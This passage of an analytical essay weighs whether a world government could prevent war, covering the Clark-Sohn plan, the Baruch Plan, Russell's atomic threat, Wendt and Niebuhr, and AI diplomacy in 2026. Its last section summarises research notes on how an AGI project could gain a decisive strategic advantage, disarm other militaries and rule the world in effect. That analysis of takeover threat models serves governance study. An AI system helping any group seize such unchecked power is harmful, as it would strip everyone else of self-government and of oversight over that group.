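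Deudney thinks the Philadelphian system may hold lessons for controlling nuclear weapons, but Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that it could work internationally. Deudney acknowledges that the system's origins depended partly on time and place. An ocean separated the states from the great powers of Europe, and their political institutions came largely from England. Members of a world union would have no such common inheritance. Even with those advantages, the American union lasted only about seventy years, so a world union of the same design would probably need something more to last for centuries.

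### How much force would be enough?

During the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that wars would cease only when it was beyond reasonable doubt that the aggressor would lose. By that test, a world government needs to be stronger than any member or likely group of members. The more weapons the members keep, the stronger it needs to be.

The smallest version of a world government would control only weapons of mass destruction. It would remove the means of fighting the most destructive kind of war, and states would give up less to create it. But all eight conflicts between states in 2025 were fought without nuclear weapons, so disarmament alone would have prevented none of them. The authority might also have to expand its powers. Two countries that once had nuclear weapons would still know how to make them, and if they fought a long conventional war, the losing side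 would be tempted to build some. To prevent that, the authority would probably have to stop the conventional war too.

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, proposed a larger version in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta calls it minimalist because it was meant to abolish war without taking on humanity's other problems. It would still have transformed the United Nations. Every country would have dismantled its armed forces in stages over ten years, leaving a world peace force as the only one with military arms.

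An elected General Assembly would have had the main responsibility for peace, with votes allotted to countries by population. An Executive Council without a veto would have replaced the Security Council. Courts would have settled legal disputes, and other disputes could have gone to a conciliation board of five mediators or to an "equity tribunal" of fifteen people elected for life by the Assembly. The tribunal's recommendation would have become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly accepted it. World courts could also have tried individuals, including heads of government, so leaders could not have counted on escaping the consequences of a war they started.

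The voting rule shows how hard it is to make such a body acceptable to everyone. If votes matched population, the United States would have about 4 per cent of them, and India and China together would have about 35 per cent. A four-fifths majority could then impose terms on the United States over the objections of every American member, while Indian and Chinese members voting together could block any decision that needed that majority. Clark and Sohn hoped that members would vote as individuals, following their own sense of justice, as they might in a national parliament, but in a dispute over territory or survival they might well vote by nation.

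Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) update the plan in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*. Their International Peace Force would have a standing component of 600,000 to 1,200,000 volunteers, plus a reserve. They estimate that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 for each person on Earth, compared with $234 per person in military spending under the present system. The UN Charter already provides for members to make forces available by agreement, but members never concluded those agreements, and a standing force would not have to wait for them.

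A force of that size could not defeat a great power that still had its army, so the plan works only if disarmament comes first or keeps pace. During the transition, the Assembly could call on designated national forces whenever its own were too weak. In practice, the great powers would be enforcing disarmament on one another before it was complete.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues also point to a small success. In December 1934 the League of Nations sent about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers to supervise a vote on the future of the Saar, a territory between France and Germany. The soldiers kept order without using their weapons. However, Germany expected to win the vote and won about 90 per cent of it, so the mission did not show whether the force could have made a great power accept defeat.

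A full world state would go further, taking over some taxation and internal policing. It could try to stop the civil wars that a more limited authority would have to leave alone, and could deal with some of their causes, such as extreme poverty. But the more a government can do, the more its members stand to lose if their opponents win control of it. Clark and Sohn made their revised Charter easier to amend than the existing one so that the organisation's powers could grow, which might have worried the members most likely to be outvoted.

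### Hidden weapons and a captured force

Cheating becomes more rewarding as disarmament proceeds. Suppose two rivals each declare 1,000 nuclear warheads and dismantle 100 a year, but one secretly keeps an extra 20. At the start, those 20 give little advantage over a rival with 1,000. After nine years, they equal a fifth of the honest state's remaining 100. A year later, only the cheating state has any warheads.

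Inspections would have to be very good to prevent this. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding the hidden warheads each year, the warheads would have about an 11 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery each year, that falls to about 0.1 per cent. Even an honest state might keep a few warheads if it suspected that its rival was doing so, so inspectors have to convince governments that others are complying as well as catch those that are not.

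A state caught hiding weapons could refuse to disarm. Economic sanctions might take years to work, and an invasion could provoke the state to use the weapons. Lopez-Claros and colleagues forbid their Peace Force to possess weapons of mass destruction, so it could not threaten to retaliate with them. The authority might then have to back down or allow other states to rearm, which would bring back international anarchy. Einstein's 1946 proposal avoided this problem by giving only the world government offensive weapons, but anyone who seized that arsenal would face no rival able to resist.

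Hidden warheads could deter an invasion or destroy a city, but they could not occupy a country. That would take an army, which is much harder to hide.

Ordinary police forces are another difficulty, because the plan lets governments keep enough armed personnel for internal order. India and China each employ more than a million police, about as many people as the Peace Force would have for the whole world. Police do not normally have tanks or aircraft, but they are organised, have small arms and are loyal to a national government. A state that wanted to rearm could begin with them, much as the American states began with their militias.

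The rules for the Peace Force are meant to make a military takeover difficult. No country could supply more than 5 per cent of the force's soldiers, or of the officers in any branch. Single-nationality units could have no more than a hundred members. The standing force would be divided among bases in 11 to 20 regions, each with 5 to 10 per cent of the total. In a force of 800,000, one country could therefore supply at most 40,000 soldiers, and plotters who took every base in a region would ordinarily control no more than 80,000 troops.

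These limits would work well against a single country trying to take over the force with its own soldiers. They would be less effective against senior commanders, since soldiers on distant bases might not know whose orders were lawful until it was too late. Nor would they stop a coalition that won control of the Assembly and gave its orders legally. Requiring more people to approve each operation would help with both dangers, but it would also make the force slower to stop a war, and a minority that wanted the war could use the rules to delay it. (Whether the risk of tyranny would make a world government not worth having is a separate question.)

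### When the claim holds

Defenders of world government compare it with the dangers of anarchy, so they do not need to show that it would end all violence. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, some prominent Americans called for the immediate creation of a world state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008) explains that they did so mainly because they believed only a world state could prevent a third world war fought with nuclear weapons, rather than out of idealism. On that view, a world government could suffer civil wars and still be a great improvement.

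Some invented figures show how this could be true. Suppose the chance of nuclear war between independent states is 0.5 per cent a year. A world government ends that danger but has a 1 per cent chance each year of a major civil war, and one such war in twenty becomes nuclear. Over a century, world government raises the chance of avoiding nuclear war from about 61 per cent to about 95 per cent. But the chance of avoiding any major civil war is only about 37 per cent, so lasting peace would still be unlikely.

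Disarmament makes the twenty-to-one ratio plausible because rebels would have to build their weapons after the fighting began, which would give the government time to negotiate or intervene. But if rebels could capture a central nuclear arsenal on the first day, civil war might be as dangerous as the international war it replaced.

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Global Democracy* (2008) that peace requires states to give up their sovereignty to a world government answerable to an elected world parliament. The dispute over state sovereignty before the American Civil War gives this some support, because leaders who think their state has kept the right to leave a union may also think it has the right to fight to do so. But Southern leaders also feared the majority, and settling who was sovereign would not have removed that fear. An elected parliament can even increase that fear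 in a group that expects to lose every vote.

Baratta expects a democratic world federation to need force no more often than democratic states do. That is reasonable if most people accept its courts and elections as they accept their own country's. Police could then deal with the few who break the law, but they could not control a third of humanity if it regarded the government as an occupying power.

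A world government would therefore probably prevent war between states if its members were effectively disarmed and no member or faction could take over the central force. To prevent civil war as well, it would need to limit the majority's power so that groups that lost a vote could still expect to be safe and have some chance of winning later. Those limits would have to remain credible as populations and wealth shifted, a condition that the compromise between the American states failed to meet. The government would have to maintain all these conditions indefinitely, because people will not forget how to rebuild the weapons.

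## Could states be brought under one government?

A world government able to keep the peace would need control of weapons that states now keep for themselves. States could hand these over by treaty, lose them to a conqueror or pool their powers a little at a time. Some theorists expect states to end up under a common authority even if nobody sets out to create one. (An AGI project might also make its owner strong enough to impose one.)

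### Agreement: the Baruch Plan

The most serious attempt at a treaty came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In January the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to work out how to control the technology. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, led a committee to decide what the United States should propose. His advisers included David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

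The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, pointed out that much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors visiting a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States would keep only safe activities, such as research with small reactors. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not need to work out its purpose, because any such plant would break the treaty. The authority would also spread its own plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have plants too, and some time to respond.

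Lilienthal's group had little to say about punishment, but Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it central. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that violators must face swift and certain penalties, and that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the veto clause was a mistake. In their view, if a great power seized atomic plants, the others would have to decide whether to fight it whatever the voting rules were, so the clause would offend the Soviet Union without making anyone safer.

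Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a ban on making, keeping and using atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing bombs within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would punish violators on its own territory. Arrangements for control could follow, and the veto would stay. In 1947 the Soviet government offered regular inspection of declared plants, but it still refused to let an international body own or run them.

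On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued until 1949, and in August of that year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

The American promise to disarm at the end was the commitment that failed. In the early stages the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory, reveal its uranium deposits and give up its bomb programme. The United States would have kept its bombs, of which it had about nine in mid-1946, and could have counted on friendly governments to outvote the Soviet Union on whether the controls were good enough. If Washington had then refused to disarm, Moscow would already have lost its best means of responding. Gromyko's proposal required the same kind of trust from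 the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. As in the worked example of shifting power, each side would have had to keep its promise only after the other had lost the ability to enforce it.

Perhaps neither government wanted an agreement. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* claims that the plan's authors quietly intended it to fail so that both countries would be free to pursue their atomic projects. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. But Lilienthal's group seems to have been sincere, and even two sincere governments would have had to decide which of them would disarm or open up first.

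### Coercion: Russell's threat

Bertrand Russell thought the United States could overcome a Soviet refusal. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the United States should use its atomic monopoly, while it lasted, to make the Soviet Union accept an international authority with sole control of atomic weapons. He expected Moscow to give in to a threat of war, but he was willing to see the threat carried out if it did not. He thought a war in which only one side had atomic bombs would be terrible, but that civilisation would recover and would then have a single authority to prevent another war. He feared that civilisation might not survive a war after both sides had large arsenals.

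Russell dropped the proposal once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. At times he denied having made the proposal, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had, and granted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared for the other side to defy it.

The threat was weaker than Russell supposed. The United States had only about fifty bombs by the middle of 1948, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so a preventive war in 1948 would have killed millions to avert something that never happened. Russell could not have known this, and the Cuban missile crisis suggests that the outcome was partly luck. Even so, his argument depended on a later war being close to certain, and he had no good evidence that it was.

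Conquest looks even harder today, because Russia and China could destroy the cities of any country that tried it. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer adds that oceans prevent any state from dominating the whole world, since armies are hard to land and supply on a hostile shore. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, reply that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, satellites and cyberattacks have made distance less of an obstacle. These make it easier to strike a distant country, but governing one still takes soldiers and local cooperation. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* uses the Iraq war to argue against a peace imposed by the United States, since the invasion provoked nationalist and tribal resistance in a country with about 0.4 per cent of the world's population.

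### Gradual integration: what Europe pooled

European governments have gone further than any others in sharing power voluntarily. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Both materials were essential for making weapons, and the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had promised that pooling them would make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The European Union grew out of this agreement. It now sets trade policy for its 27 members, and its court's rulings override national law in the areas where they have pooled their powers. Most members also share a currency.

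They have not pooled their armies. In 1952 the same six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community with a common army, but the French parliament refused to ratify it in 1954. The Union's present treaty leaves each member solely responsible for its own national security. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* points out that the Union could not stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq and did little to stop the war in nearby Bosnia. Britain later left the Union under a clause that lets any member leave. Such a clause makes it safer to join, but a world government with the same rule could not keep a state disarmed once it wanted to leave.

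France and Germany have not fought since 1945, so gradual integration may well have helped. It is hard to say how much, because they were also democracies, allies against the Soviet Union and hosts to American troops. The troops matter most for how to build a common government, because they protected every member from the others and from outsiders, so no member had to trust the new institutions with its survival.

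A world union would have no outside protector and would have to include governments that the European Union would not admit. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, favoured building up global institutions step by step. But he estimated that a quarter to a half of the world's people lived under some form of authoritarian rule, so a representative world body would give many seats to governments that do not answer to their own citizens. He also thought that some UN plans for disasters and disease outbreaks were excellent, but that nobody had the power to enforce them.

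### Drift: Wendt's inevitable world state

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the American political theorist Alexander Wendt argued that two pressures will eventually produce a world state, and he guessed that it would emerge within about two hundred years. The first pressure is that war is becoming more destructive, which makes independence less and less safe. The second is the struggle for recognition, in which people and groups will risk their lives to have others accept them as equals with rights.

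Unequal recognition does not last, in Wendt's view. Those at the bottom resist, and holding them down is expensive. Those at the top gain little satisfaction from the respect of people whom they consider inferior. The only stable arrangement is for each side to recognise the other fully. Wendt traced how this would play out between states in five stages:

1. In a system of states, none accepts another's right to exist, so wars can end in conquest.
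2. In a society of states, they recognise one another's sovereignty. They still fight, but for limited aims.
3. In a world society, states stop using war to settle their disputes, and the recognition of rights extends to individuals across borders. One aggressive state can still upset the peace.
4. Under collective security, states join to defend any member that is attacked. Each can still opt out when it suits them.
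5. In a world state, nobody can opt out, because a common authority holds the monopoly on legitimate organised violence and enforces everyone's right to recognition.

Wendt accepted that the process could go backwards, and that a world state could leave local cultures and politics largely alone. He thought a world state was inevitable because every earlier stage is unstable, so the world keeps changing until it reaches the last one.

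Vaughn Shannon criticized Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable in a 2005 reply, *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*. Wendt was known for arguing that anarchy has no fixed logic and that its effects depend on how states come to see one another. Shannon objected that an inevitable outcome contradicts this view, because leaders who can really choose can stop at a society of states or abandon collective security. Wendt answered that individuals can choose freely while the system as a whole still tends towards one result, because people who are denied recognition will keep pushing for it.

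Shannon's argument is stronger. A persistent tendency toward an outcome makes it more likely, but other forces can hold it back for as long as they last, and a large enough war could end the process. Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons give states a strong reason to unite, but thinks they may choose anarchy anyway and suffer a nuclear war. The last stage also poses a problem. Many groups that now fight for recognition, such as Kurdish movements in Turkey, are fighting a state that already rules them. A world state would have to satisfy such groups far better than existing states do, or it too would be unstable.

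### Three theories and one destination

Jebari and Adler do not rely on Wendt alone. Their question is whether humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of a few centuries in which the risk of extinction is unusually high and after which it falls permanently to a very low level. They think a "world system of governance" could bring about the fall, and that several schools of international relations give reasons to expect one:

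- Realists, who think that states mainly seek security, may conclude that nuclear weapons make anarchy too dangerous. Deudney's version is a set of shared controls over the most destructive weapons.
- Constructivists, who emphasise ideas and identities, have Wendt's argument from recognition.
- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war between states becomes practically impossible, as it has within the European Union.

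An argument of this form can be stronger than any of its parts. If each route had a 20 per cent chance of success and the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 49 per cent. But they are not independent, because a single great-power war or a long period of nationalist government could block all three routes. The theories also disagree about why states act as they do, so if one is right, the other two lose much of their support. And each school has members who expect no such outcome. The realist Mearsheimer, for example, thinks that institutions mostly serve the powerful states that set them up.

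Jebari and Adler's evidence on timing is thin. They cite the growth of international institutions and of trade, which rose from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. Most of that growth came before the financial crisis of 2008, when the figure was already about 61 per cent. A trend in trade may also be weak evidence of when states will give up their armies.

The end state is also vaguer than a world government. A world system of governance has to make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that its members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A union of sovereign states could do all this without any power to compel them. Jebari and Adler treat the differences between such a union and a world government as unimportant for the risk of extinction, but those differences affect whether the peace would last, because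 a voluntary union could not force a powerful member that changed its mind to comply.

Waiting for a world state is also risky. Jebari and Adler quote the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 31 per cent chance of such a disaster within Wendt's two hundred years. Ord's figure is a personal judgement and covers all such catastrophes, not only war. Still, a world state that arrived in two centuries would come too late for the most dangerous part of the period it is supposed to end.

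### Niebuhr's objection

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that most plans for world government had the order of events wrong, because a government cannot create the community on which it depends. People obey the law mainly because they feel they belong to the community behind it. Police can control a few people who do not feel this, but not most of a society. A constitution written for people with no sense of belonging together would therefore have little authority, however well designed it was.

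Niebuhr accepted that economic dependence, the fear of a common catastrophe and a sense of moral duty to people everywhere connect all of humanity, but he judged these ties too weak to support a world government. He pointed out that peoples have often united against a common enemy, but never simply because they feared each other. He also rejected the world federalists' favourite example, the American Constitution, because the thirteen states had already fought a war together and the framers set out to make "a more perfect union" of one that already existed.

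Federalists replied that a world government could be founded before a world community existed, because a government helps to create its own community. Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, led a committee that published a draft world constitution in 1948. He argued that laws and institutions educate people, and that living under the American Constitution had taught Americans to support it.

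History supports part of this reply. Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) describes how many people in rural France hardly thought of themselves as French until late in the nineteenth century. According to an official survey of 1863, no French was spoken in more than a fifth of the country's communes. Schools, railways and military service did much to turn the people who lived there into part of a nation. But the French state was by then centuries old and had an army that no village could resist, so it could rely on obedience while loyalty developed. A new world government would have to survive its early years with little loyalty or obedience.

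So Niebuhr overstated his case if he meant that community must always come before government. But he was right that a government needs some other source of strength until a community forms. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, by about 1960 he and his fellow realist Hans Morgenthau had come to think that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, though neither could say how to create one.

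### Trust before enforcement

The Baruch Plan's failure and Niebuhr's objection come from the same problem. States have to trust each other to create an enforcer, and they need one because they lack that trust.

Suppose that a state would gain 10 if it and its rival both disarmed, but would lose 90 if it disarmed and the rival cheated. If it keeps its weapons, it gains and loses nothing, so it should disarm only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the rival will comply. Now suppose that a strong authority could step in early and cut the loss from being cheated to 10. The state would then need to be only 50 per cent sure. The authority would make agreement far easier, but only after the states had given it the means to act, and they would have to take that first step while the threshold was still 90 per cent.

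Dividing disarmament into ten equal steps reduces the loss from one betrayal from 90 to 9, and it gives a rival that wants the remaining gains a reason to behave. But each step offers a gain of 1 and a risk of losing 9, so a state considering one step alone still needs to be 90 per cent sure that its rival will comply. The rival's reason to behave also weakens as the process nears its end, because a cheat then has little left to gain by cooperating and, as the example of the hidden warheads shows, a small secret arsenal is at its most valuable.

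Some states have escaped the circle. The authority can grow with each step, so that it is already strong when the stakes are highest. An outsider can guarantee the early agreements, as the United States did in Western Europe. A common enemy can make members less likely to betray the agreement, and a conqueror can unite states without any trust between them. Only the first of these methods could create a world government without a war, because nobody would be outside it to act as a guarantor or an enemy. Gradual steps with growing enforcement are therefore the most plausible peaceful route, though nobody has taken it as far as the control of nuclear weapons.

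### What publics say

The public is less hostile to world government than the idea's absence from politics suggests. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with power over the armed forces of all nations, including their own. The Cold War removed the idea from serious politics within a few years.

In the most careful recent study of public support for world government, *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed people in 17 countries around the world, including the United States. Because "world government" can suggest anything from a parliament to a dictatorship, they varied the description. Some respondents were asked about a world government with no further details, and others about one that was democratic, limited to global issues, or both. Respondents were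 assigned a description at random, so differences between the groups come from the wording rather than from who was in them. Support was higher when the government was democratic or limited to global issues, and most people in most of the countries favoured a government of that kind, with the United States the main exception.

These answers suggest that many people object to a tyrannical or unlimited world government more than to the idea itself, but they are weak evidence that voters would accept a real one. Respondents who favor a democratic world government have not had to think about foreign inspectors in army bases or losing a vote on a matter of national survival, which opponents would emphasize in a real campaign. American opinion also matters more than the country's share of the world's population, because no such government could work without the United States. In countries where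 rulers do not face free elections, public support may make no difference.

### Diplomacy on AI in late 2026

AI has revived the argument about international control, with modest results so far. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump took a similar line at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, he promised not to stifle the technology and renamed it "super intelligence".

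The day before, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had issued a joint statement. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also invites UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China or India. enikos.gr's *AI* reports that they did not ask for a pause in development. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

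Even that would be far from a world government. The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The United States and China have begun their own talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they would meet by November. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent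 says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced after the summit that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general statement from Xi, who called for coordination to keep AI under human control.

A warning channel would be worth having because it could prevent a war that starts from a mistake. But neither the United States nor China has given anyone the right to inspect its systems, and the two remain rivals. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected.

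The need for unanimity has slowed wider talks. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules soon. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, were opposed. Because every member had to agree, the meeting produced only two more years of talks, which may end in optional rules. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states at a summit in Barbados to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

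The boldest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-governmental organization. Their draft treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until it can be made safe. It would ban anyone from training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods could make up for less computing.

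Governments would verify compliance by tracing chips, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal group hoped to trace uranium. This could work because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members would pressure non-members with export controls and sanctions, and would disrupt dangerous projects if those measures failed.

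| Initiative | Would it bind states? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by 20 countries | No | Nobody; the signatories want UN members to explore an institution |
| US-China dialogue | No published binding terms | Each government polices itself |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Not yet, and any member can block a binding rule | Undecided |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Yes, on AI training and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China |

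The draft treaty comes closest to world government, but only within a single field. Its members could coerce a small country, but nobody would have authority over the United States or China. If either broke the agreement, the other could only retaliate or go back to racing. That may be enough while each can see what the other is doing and both fear the technology more than they want it. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Miotti (2026) is among those trying to create it, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

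Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that major changes in the institutions of world order require a crisis, citing the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. He allows for exceptions, such as the swift 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. A crisis may be necessary for a world government, but the record suggests that it would not be sufficient. The Baruch Plan failed even though it was proposed less than a year after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the League and the United Nations both left states with their own armies.

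## Could advanced AI create a world authority?

States that distrust one another struggle to create a common enforcer, and new weapons may leave too little time to build one gradually. Advanced AI might provide a shortcut. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two ways. One country or coalition could become so much more powerful than the rest of the world combined that it governed in practice, even without the others' agreement. Or the major powers could agree to stronger global government because they needed it to manage explosive technological change and stop racing one another. Two short, openly speculative pieces from 2026 develop these ideas.

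### From AI project to world government

The case for the first possibility comes from Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill and Hadshar describe the note as closer to work in progress than a finished paper. They assume that engineers can align AI, that is, make it pursue the goals the engineers intend.

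Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide the system's goals and write them into a constitution or specification. No such document covers every case, so someone has to interpret it and approve changes. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control how the AGI and its successors behave, because the AGI would help build those successors.

The AGI then speeds up AI research, and the project soon has superintelligence. Unless others act quickly, this gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar think the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm every other military without bloodshed. It might also prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. They call these examples speculative but plausible.

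At that point the project would effectively be a world government, because it would decide what happens to everyone else. It could publish its models or hand them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

The project might not even have to fight. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which a lead grows by itself. Two economies follow the same curve, *e* to the power *t*², so their growth rate keeps rising, but one is a period ahead. When the one behind reaches *t* = 1, the leader's economy is about 20 times as large. When it reaches *t* = 2, the leader's is about 150 times as large. If the growth rate were constant, as in ordinary exponential growth (*e* to the power *t*), the leader would stay about 2.7 times as large.

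### How fast, how long and how concentrated

MacAskill and Hadshar think the outcome depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the intelligence explosion. A faster explosion gives rivals less time to respond, and a longer one produces a more capable final system. The explosion is concentrated if the project can keep improving its AI without help from outsiders, such as foreign chip suppliers. They say that nobody knows how fast, long or concentrated an explosion would be, and that current evidence does not rule out an extreme result on all three.

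MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, after allowing for slow physical experiments. They project that AI research capability would grow at least ten billion-fold in the decade after it matched human researchers, even if computing power stopped growing. That is a million times more than needed, so progress could still be that fast even if their figures were far off. But their estimate is weak evidence that power would become concentrated, because the whole world could speed up without any one project pulling ahead.

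If progress is slow or widely shared, the first project to build AGI will not become a world government. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which one AGI controls everything with one in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist, perhaps for a long time. States with evenly matched AIs would live in anarchy, much as they do now.

Deliberately keeping power spread out may be hard. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* points out that a gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while the power from an AI that can improve itself or design superweapons is not limited in this way. Anyone who wanted to share AI as a check on the leaders would have to share systems strong enough to resist them but too weak for a takeover. According to the essay, this would be difficult, though sharing weaker models in the near term might do some good.

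Existing governments could also intervene. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to rule the world, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. No domestic authority could do the same to a government project, but foreign governments could threaten war or withhold equipment that chipmakers need. They could demand a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in return for backing down. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure.

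Rivals could also steal the weights, but they would need enough computers to run the model, and how much it helped them would depend on the speed of progress. Suppose a thief needs three months to put a stolen model to use. If the best AI doubles in capability every year, the stolen model will by then be about 84 per cent as capable as the leader's newest one. If capability doubles every month, it will be only an eighth as capable.

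The remaining option is to attack the project before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a "threat of sabotage" regime, in which countries deter one another from building dangerous AI by being ready to disrupt it. Such a regime works only if each country can see what the others are doing. The paper therefore recommends early agreements against secret projects and suggests that tracking the location of all AI chips would make a hidden data centre much less likely.

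A project can therefore become a world government only if it advances too fast for rivals to copy its progress and they don't recognize the danger in time to attack successfully. If they attack and fail, the new authority will still have started with the kind of war it was supposed to end.

### Designing a project that might end up ruling

MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively make six suggestions for setting up an AGI project that might become a world government, but they do not claim that these are best overall. Putting a government in charge, for instance, might concentrate power further, because governments face fewer checks than companies do.

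They nevertheless suggest that a government should lead the project. A company's AGI would be controlled by the chief executive or by the board and largest shareholders, and companies have no experience governing political power. The chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it once the AGI was working. They also expect that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, but in a hurry and without foreign partners.

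Their second suggestion is to involve several governments, so that no single leader can turn the project into an autocracy. They suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four such leaders had to cooperate to seize control, the chance that all four would want to would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes the risks are independent. But if there were a 5 per cent chance of a world crisis that brought authoritarians to power in all four countries, the risk would be at least 5 per cent, about thirty times as high.

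An agreement to share control of advanced AI would also have little effect if one country held all the computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal group planned a similar safeguard for nuclear plants.

The most contentious suggestion is that the members should be democracies and not all the countries of the world. MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons:

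- The United States would have to give up a great deal of power in a global democracy. It might refuse and build AGI alone.
- Adding the rest of the world would bring in fewer new moral views than the first step away from autocracy. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.
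- In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the eight countries most likely to join, including the United States, Japan and Germany, only 31 per cent did.

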